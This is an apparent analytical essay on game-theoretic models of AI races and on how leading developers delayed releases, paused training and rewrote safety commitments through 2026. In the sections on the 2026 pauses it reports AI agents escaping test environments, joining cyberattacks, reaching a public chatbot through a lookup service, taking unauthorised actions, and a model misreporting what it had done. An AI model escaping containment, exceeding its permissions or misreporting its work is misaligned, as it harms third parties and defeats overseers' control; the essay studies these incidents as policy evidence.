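The letter e stands for *enmity*. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader's precaution is s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The follower would then win, with a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

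s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader gets nothing from a disaster, so it wants to be as careful as it can without losing. In equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice, the leader's precaution is Δ/e, or complete if Δ is at least e.

### A two-month lead and a six-month lead

The model has no unit of time, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that complete precautions would delay a team by ten months. A two-month lead, roughly what the first American company now has over the second, is then a Δ of 0.2. A six-month lead, roughly what the United States now has over China, is a Δ of 0.6. Let e be 0.8 in both cases.

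| | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's precaution, Δ/e | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Time the leader spends on it | 2.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Time the follower spends | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Chance of disaster | 75% | 25% |

The leader spends slightly more than its whole lead in each case. It can do so because the follower also takes a few precautions, since a disaster would hurt it too. The rule that safety work must take less time than the lead assumes that the follower never slows down. If e were 1, the follower would gain nothing from the leader's success and would take no precautions, so the leader could spend exactly its lead.

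With these numbers, a leader needs to be eight months ahead to take all ten months of precautions. If the two teams are level, neither takes any and disaster is certain. This extreme result assumes that the slightest advantage decides the race. Nobody has measured e for real companies, so the percentages only illustrate how the model works. Still, the leader in this model is entirely willing to spend its lead, and only competition from the follower stops it from taking more precautions.

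### More rivals, more enmity and more information

If enmity, e, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a leader two months ahead can spend five months on precautions instead of two and a half.

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If μ and the enmity between teams, e, are both 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams.

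An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a different danger: when more companies share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed and less into safety. Beyond a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI.

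The most surprising results concern information. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the chance of disaster with two teams.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile race where skill matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder race where skill matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

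The race is at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, as when they know more, because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would win. In the hostile race, publishing every team's capability increases the danger. A strong team that knows only its own capability assumes it is probably well ahead and is careful, but it cuts its precautions if it learns that a rival is close behind. In the milder race, it is better for both teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own, because the leader can then see how far ahead it is and knows that the follower wouldn't much mind losing.

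These are averages over every possible gap. A leader that learns its lead Δ is at least e takes complete precautions in either race, so information can do harm only when it reveals a lead smaller than e.

### Luck and desperate followers

In reality a team that is slightly behind sometimes wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. If one state's score is higher than its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

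1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*. When d is 0.2, the state ahead wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners.

Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, it is safer when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. They expect races to become more decisive as the technology gets closer and the remaining steps become clearer. If that is true of AI, it might be safer for companies to compare their capabilities early but not in the last stage.

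Secrecy can mislead a state that thinks it is behind. In the late 1950s, for example, Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had. The United States believed them and built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

Followers can be even more dangerous if they can gamble on an unfinished technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and decide when to deploy. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower waits unless it catches up, so a clear lead is safer than a tie. But if the states are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower deploys early because it has little other chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A longer lead can therefore make this race more dangerous, which never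 happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are known. This matters for any plan to lengthen the American lead over China and use the extra time for safety.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two countries that can either race or pause. Both race if they are nearly level and don't fear a catastrophe enough, and both pause if both fear it enough. In an intermediate case, which the paper calls "Subversion", the country ahead pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the country behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

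Some evidence suggests that people behave like these followers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's previous move. A simple game can't show how a company's board would behave, but the result fits the models.

### A leader that lets its rival catch up

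The models so far end when somebody wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that earn profits continuously and can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the more advanced of their AIs is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both companies' profits.

A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Let λ be the danger of racing, averaged in a suitable way over the race. If the companies start level, with safety knowledge keeping up, there are three possibilities:

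| Danger of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

With an α of 2, a β of 1 and a g of one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where λ is 0.9, which is between them, so either outcome can last. One company starts slightly ahead. If it expects its rival to pace once they are level, it gives up its entire lead by slowing to the speed of safety knowledge until the rival catches up. Both then pace for good, and the future is safe.

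If the rival will race whatever happens, slowing down gains the leader only a short safe period. In the model's units, the leader earns 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races from the start, and this 1.5% difference is enough to make it race. So whether a leader spends its lead can depend on what it expects to happen after the lead is gone. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader keeps racing even against a rival that would cooperate, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

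Better information about rivals can help companies keep pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in Armstrong and colleagues' hostile race, news of a close rival can only tempt teams to cut corners, because they choose once and can't respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond, so each has a reason to keep pacing if its rival would notice cheating and start to race. If companies see one another's models only after release, a company that cheats can build up a lead before anyone reacts. For a middling level of danger, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators to shorten it. Better information doesn't help if the danger is below the lower limit, because the companies would rather race anyway.

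Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models two companies that can't start again once they stop. Each is unsure whether its rival is rational enough ever to stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection helps both stop early only once it is fast enough.

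### Where the assumptions fit AI companies badly

Armstrong and colleagues model a race with a single finish line. But AI companies release new models several times a year, and one that falls behind can regain the lead, as OpenAI and Google both did in the winter of 2025–26. Losing one round should therefore make a company less desperate than losing the whole race. The assumption of a single finish line would fit better if automating AI research gave one company an irreversible advantage.

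The prize is also the same however narrowly a team wins. In the actual AI market, a company in second place keeps many of its customers, and a leader can charge more if it is far ahead than if it is barely ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic here because profits depend on both companies' progress.

A third problem is the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A careless follower might release a dangerous system months after the leader has built a safe one, which is why Yudkowsky thought the leader would have to stop everyone else. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, the race becomes more dangerous. If enmity is high, states take fewer precautions, because each state's precautions slow it down as much as before but now protect against only part of the danger.

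Finally, the teams in the model can't talk or make agreements, whereas the leading AI companies already discuss safety with one another. Armstrong and colleagues recognise this limit. They recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and suggest that teams could agree to be more careful than they would be in equilibrium.

In the model, the teams also agree about how dangerous their technology is, whereas real companies disagree. A follower that thinks its AI is safe has less reason to hold back, which leaves the leader less time. Precautions also always slow a team down in the model, but better security can lengthen a real lead by making theft harder.

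### What each plan would need

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company that builds a lead and then uses it for precautions needs a lead of at least e × T months, where T is the number of months that complete precautions take. In the example, that is eight months, and no American company has a lead close to that. The rival must also not be desperate enough to gamble, as it is in Stafford and colleagues' model. Armstrong and colleagues treat capabilities as fixed, so their model can't show whether trying to get ahead speeds up everyone else.

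OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause works by removing the leader's closest follower. In the earlier example, OpenAI was two months behind the leader and a third company was five months behind. With an e of 0.8, OpenAI's departure lets the leader spend 6.25 months on precautions instead of 2.5. In effect, OpenAI promised to act as though it had zero enmity towards a safety-conscious rival, a promise it would hardly need if that were already true. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a different exchange, in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Access to those discoveries gives the follower a reason to keep its word, which OpenAI's clause doesn't.

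Anthropic's race to the top depends on other companies changing, either by becoming less hostile or by needing less time for precautions. If published safety methods cut the time needed for complete precautions from ten months to five, a leader with a two-month lead can take half of them instead of a quarter. But a careful company that stays just behind the leader does harm in this model, because its own precautions have no effect unless it wins, and its closeness forces the leader to take fewer. Safety improvements can also backfire. Stafford and colleagues find that making a risky technology slightly safer can lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited.

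A promise to pause near a danger threshold matters only if it makes the company do something it wouldn't otherwise choose. Anthropic's main promise in Appendix A applies only while the company has a significant lead, and a self-interested leader in this model would use its lead for precautions anyway. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse promises, but their payoffs imply that an unconditional one could reduce the risk. Suppose a leader two months ahead binds itself to all ten months of precautions. The follower can then take almost eight months of precautions and still win, which it prefers to losing. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 75% to just over 20%.

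Making that promise would lower the leader's payoff from 0.25 to 0.16, so it wouldn't make it. With a one-month lead and an e of 0.5, it would make the promise, because its payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.45. The promise has to be binding, since the leader would later be tempted to trim its precautions just enough to win after all. There must also be no third company close to the follower, or those two would race each other.

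Companies that slow down together act something like one team, whose lead is the gap to the nearest outsider. A six-month lead over China allows 7.5 months of precautions if each government thinks the other's success would be 80% as bad as a disaster (e = 0.8), but only six if it thinks the two would be equally bad. The companies also have to detect cheating quickly, and the danger has to be great enough that they prefer slowing down to racing. If the outsider breaks an agreement, the lead gives them some time to react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between two countries. In that model, a follower that breaks the agreement must first erase the lead, which it does faster if it relies little on knowledge spreading from the leader.

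*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a common rule could add to the AI Futures Project's illustrative race, with three identical companies competing. A common limit on research, chosen to be best for the three jointly, would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one company kept to the limit, the others would slow down, but not by as much. Requiring all three to put a quarter of their compute into safety, while letting them race with the rest, would leave the risk at 54%.

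## What leading developers did when they were ahead

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a company takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Real companies have held back their best AI systems several times since 2022, and have rushed them out at other times. Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

### Delaying a release or delaying training

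A company first *pretrains* a model on an enormous amount of text, which can take up much of the company's computing power for months. It then trains the model further, largely through *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for doing them well. Staff usually start using the model before customers can buy it.

A company that delays only a model's release loses sales but keeps its lead in capability, because its researchers can still use the model. If it delays training, or stops its own staff from using a new model, its next model arrives later and its lead shrinks. Karnofsky's Magma scenario and Greenblatt's Plan C both depend on a company being willing to give up part of its lead in this way.

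A pause in training usually stops only some of a company's research. Suppose that the paused work normally accounts for a share q of the company's progress, and that the pause lasts d weeks. If rivals carry on at their usual speed, the company loses about

q × d weeks

of its lead. Pausing half of its research for two weeks costs it one week. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which implies a q of 5% to 7%.

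| Case | Lead at the time | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Ahead of public models, by Anthropic's account | Release | Almost a year |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | About a year, as it turned out | Release | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Ahead on some cybersecurity tests | General release | No general release |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | In the top two with Anthropic | Some training and internal use | 2 weeks, and longer for some work |
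| Anthropic, summer 2026 | In the top two with OpenAI | Some training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Possibly behind Anthropic | Training, internal use and one release | No fixed end; release cancelled |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | First in a public ranking | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |

### The first Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research and didn't release it until March 2023. By waiting, it gave up a valuable chance to be first, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and quickly became the best-known AI company in the world.

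Anthropic probably gave up little of its lead in capability by waiting to release a chatbot, because it continued its research. The lead was short, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, in August 2022. Safety may not have been Anthropic's only reason for waiting. It was a small research company that had never sold a product, and a popular chatbot would have needed many more chips and staff.

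OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, and said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. More than 50 outside experts looked for ways to make the model cause harm. The group now called METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI also used the time to make GPT-4 more useful, so some of the delay was ordinary product development.

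In the safety document it published with GPT-4, OpenAI said the danger of a race was one reason it had taken so long to release the model. It had asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up the field, and they predicted that waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra delay. By then it had done a great deal to start the race by releasing ChatGPT with a weaker model, which led Google to rush out its own chatbot. Microsoft had also been running GPT-4 in its Bing search engine since February, and the Bing chatbot had insulted and threatened some users.

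OpenAI then had about a year in which no released model beat GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. In April 2023, Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. He was correcting an open letter that had asked developers to pause, and he didn't describe the decision as a safety measure. OpenAI may have waited because it wasn't ready to start, rather than to use its lead for safety, and it kept building on GPT-4 in the meantime.

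### Shorter tests in closer races

OpenAI tested some later models much faster. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. By then, several other companies had models about as good as the original GPT-4.

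OpenAI still had the top score on Epoch AI's index when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Altman responded by calling the new competition invigorating and saying that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

Google took first place at the end of March. In April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check its next models, including o3. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had taken two months to discover. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

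OpenAI spent months on testing when it was far ahead and days when it wasn't, as the model predicts. Better tools explain some of the change, and a company that releases several AI models a year can use what it learns from each to test the next. But automation can't easily replace two months of people trying things nobody had thought of before.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic used its head start to give access to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

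The head start was short in some respects, because later the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was better at some kinds of hacking. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but kept restricting access to its Mythos models.

Anthropic had other reasons to limit access. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to millions of customers. The announcement also brought the company a lot of attention, and the selected organisations included some of its largest potential customers.

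Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February, before outsiders knew it existed. Restricting access to the model cost the company sales, but it also prevented competitors from buying Anthropic's best research tool or training their own models on its outputs. The restriction therefore probably lengthened Anthropic's lead.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that thousands of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and that hundreds of them were taking part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

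OpenAI used the two-week pause to isolate its test environments more thoroughly from the internet, test its own defences by attacking them, and extend its monitoring to more of its training. The monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers. This extra computing continues after the pause, so it may slow OpenAI more in the long run than the pause did.

On 7 August, before the first problem was fully solved, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a second: an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached its "critical" danger threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of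 Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

Eleven days later, a significant amount of that work and OpenAI's largest planned RL run were still on hold. The company was moving safety research to the new secure systems first. A written danger threshold had slowed OpenAI's training and internal use, at what the company called "great cost", while a close rival could benefit.

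Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It did so after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape from a test and alerts a human, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Since April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

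The two companies paused at around the same time, so neither can have lost much ground to the other. They hadn't agreed to pause together, but both had trained their agents in similar ways and run into similar trouble. By early September no other leading developer had disclosed a pause, so Google and the Chinese companies may have gained a few weeks on them.

These pauses were more like repairs than a leader's decision to give up some of its lead. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Nolan thought they were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

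### OpenAI's second pause and cancelled release

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI's repairs, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could still use a service for looking up website addresses, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company again paused training its most advanced models and stopped running the most capable ones until it had strengthened its systems.

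OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, says that OpenAI would start a new run with more alignment measures and that ChatGPT would stay available throughout. Anthropic had given up sales of Mythos Preview while continuing its research, whereas OpenAI kept selling its products but interrupted its research, losing time and the work already put into the run.

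On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (*Wall Street Journal*), reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

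OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers didn't wait very long, but it ranked behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The delays may have lost OpenAI the top position, though Anthropic was probably already ahead when they happened.

OpenAI had strong reasons besides safety to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its agents had attacked government websites in the United States and Australia, and Parrack notes that OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. It announced the cancellation a day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump. Releasing the model could also have driven away customers, because an agent that misreports its own work is a bad product.

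Even so, OpenAI gave up more than Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict for a company with little or no lead. In the model, a disaster hurts every team equally, but the accidents in 2026 damaged OpenAI's reputation far more than its rivals', which gave it a reason to be careful even in the closest race. That incentive works for visible, survivable failures, but it would do much less to prevent a rare catastrophe that gave no warning.

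### The delay that Amodei disclosed in November

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary, as Lotz reported.

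Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). These staff had worked on pretraining, RL and running models efficiently. If they stay in their new jobs after January, the transfer could slow Anthropic's progress more than the pretraining delay.

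This is the case closest to the plan of building a lead and then using it up. Anthropic was first in at least one public ranking, and it delayed training without an accident forcing it to. But it delayed only one part of its research, which is why Lifland's estimate of the effect is in days. It can also keep selling its current models while it waits.

The delay may have put Anthropic at little disadvantage for other reasons. Replying to StanislavKrym, the commenter RogerDearnaley pointed out that OpenAI had already had to slow down by about as much that autumn. Another, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case the delay would have barely slowed its work. A third commenter answered that somebody inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public.

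Anthropic's shares had begun trading 11 days earlier, and a Congress more interested in regulating AI takes office in January, so a show of restraint was useful to the company. Mowshowitz says more generally that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice for reasons outsiders can't easily see.

### Twice as fast as a year earlier

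On 5 November, a few weeks before Amodei's announcement, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which makes the company's restraint look small.

Anthropic invited METR to examine its research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

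The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

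METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic has very probably sped up, but "twice" is a rough central estimate, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

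Anthropic responded to a draft of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair concern for a company that wants the field to slow down, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the report, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

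Anthropic was more confident in public than in private about how far it was from doubling its research speed. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

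Most of the year METR studied came before Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay of 12 September, and Anthropic's acceleration was one of his main reasons for writing it. METR's finding therefore doesn't show that Anthropic called for a slowdown and then sped up. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic's lead was growing, because METR didn't measure how fast OpenAI and Google were moving.

A stronger objection is that the delay seems small compared with what Anthropic gained by accelerating. At twice its old speed, Anthropic made 24 months' worth of progress in 12 months, even though it paused some training for several weeks in the summer. If it had stopped all research for six weeks this winter, it would have lost 12 weeks of progress at the old speed, about a quarter of what it had gained by accelerating. By Lifland's estimate, the actual delay sets it back by less than one week at the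 old speed.

### What outsiders cannot see

In the known cases, companies have delayed releases by up to a year, but they have delayed only some of their training, and only by weeks. No leading developer is publicly known to have stopped all its capability research, or to have deliberately given up first place by delaying training.

The known cases are not a fair sample. A company has good reasons to announce a delay that makes it look responsible, but few to announce that it shortened a test. The public learned about GPT-4o's week of testing because employees talked to reporters. Some restraint also stays hidden, at least for a while. Anthropic first wrote about its decision to hold back Claude around the time it released the model. A company that postponed a training run might never mention it, to avoid revealing its schedule to rivals.

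Outsiders also can't see what a company would otherwise have done. Anthropic's six-week delay is counted from a date it had never published. It isn't clear how Anthropic is using the chips set aside for pretraining in the meantime. If it is using them for other capability research, the delay reduces its lead much less. Even METR, which had what it called unprecedented access to Anthropic's internal data, didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

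Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions without revealing much to competitors. They could record the planned start of each large training run in advance, then report how late it started and what share of the chips went to safety work during the delay.

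## Whether narrow leads explain why the plans were rewritten

Between 2023 and 2026, the gap between the two leading American companies shrank from about a year to about two months. Over the same period, developers loosened or left out several of their promises to slow down. The dates of these changes only partly fit the obvious explanation, which is that a company can't keep such promises when a rival is just behind it. Anthropic's leaders have given much the same explanation.

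| Date | Change | State of the race |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards aren't ready, except in an extreme emergency | GPT-4 halfway through its year in front |
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its exception for careless rivals | OpenAI newly ahead with its first reasoning model |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind warns that its safeguards may depend on what rivals do | OpenAI ahead, soon after DeepSeek released R1 |
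| March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define the tests for each safety level in advance | Google has just taken first place |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard | OpenAI retook first place in April |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Top three companies within about five weeks |
| April 2026 | OpenAI publishes principles without the stop-and-assist promise | OpenAI about two months ahead among released models |
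| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model and asks for legal limits | Anthropic first in a public ranking |

If narrow leads alone drove the revisions, companies should have loosened their promises most when leads were narrowest. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite fits this pattern, but some other changes don't. Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals are careless early in a stretch of more than six months when OpenAI held first place. OpenAI published its principles three days after releasing a model that put it about two months ahead of Google.

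Companies also change their promises when no obvious race explains the change. OpenAI's mission statement once included a line about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. Willison found that the company removed the line in 2018, the year it published its charter and four years before it released ChatGPT.

The timing of the changes fits better with how soon each promise would apply than with narrow leads. In May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using one without safeguards. That reasoning may well be right, but the timing was convenient for Anthropic. In February 2026, it replaced its threshold for automated AI research two weeks after saying it was struggling to rule out that a model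 had crossed the old one.

A promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until it is about to apply, so the company has most reason to reconsider it then. A close rival makes the promise harder to keep at that point. Models have approached the thresholds while the gaps between companies have narrowed, and a handful of dates isn't enough to fully separate these two causes of the rewritten plans.

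### The reasons Anthropic gave

When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic said that its danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had acted slowly, that Washington had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic could have defined these safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

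Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave a further reason. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*, as quoted by Semafor, that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

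Only the argument about competitors depends directly on a close race. The thresholds would be just as ambiguous, and Congress just as slow, if Anthropic were a year ahead. Ambiguity, slow governments and very demanding safeguards suggest that a pause might be long and might not persuade anyone else to act, but they don't by themselves justify dropping the promise. A company a year ahead could accept such a pause much more easily than one five weeks ahead. Anthropic's case for the rewrite therefore depends on the race being close, even if that doesn't explain why it acted in that month.

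No developer had yet paused and been overtaken by a careless one, so the danger described in Anthropic's policy was also a forecast. Anthropic wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in the July version.

The pauses later in 2026 were a partial test. OpenAI may have lost first place because of its pause, but the company that benefited was Anthropic, which was far from the least careful developer. Most of the pauses lasted weeks, so they are poor evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

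### What the chief executives said in January

A month before the rewrite, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, discussed slowing AI development at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which published a transcript. Hassabis expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years. He thought a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei thought AGI could take only one or two years, and wished Hassabis's forecast were right.

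When the moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, only the competition "between me and Demis" would remain, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. On another panel, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that every company and country joined, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

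Amodei was worried about America's lead over China, which is a different obstacle from the one in Kaplan's remark. If he was right about Hassabis, American companies five weeks apart could still have stopped together for a few months. In the February policy, Anthropic wrote about competitors in general and didn't distinguish American ones from Chinese ones, so it is hard to tell which of its leads it considered too short.

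### What OpenAI left unexplained

Altman gave no reason for leaving the stop-and-assist promise out of OpenAI's April principles, and he didn't mention a close race. OpenAI may have decided to abandon the promise, or it may have written a short list that covered other topics.

He did explain some of the thinking behind the principles, and it fits badly with the old clause. He recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and calls this "a misplaced worry". The episode led OpenAI to what it calls *iterative deployment*, releasing systems one at a time so that society can get used to each before the next.

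The clause assumed that the final period before AGI would be recognisable. If AI arrives in many steps and several companies sell each one, there is no obvious moment to stop and help. Willison noticed that the AGI term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft appeared to end on 27 April, the day after Altman published the principles. The timing could be a coincidence, but OpenAI seems to have been relying less on AGI as a single endpoint. It could have made that change even without a close rival.

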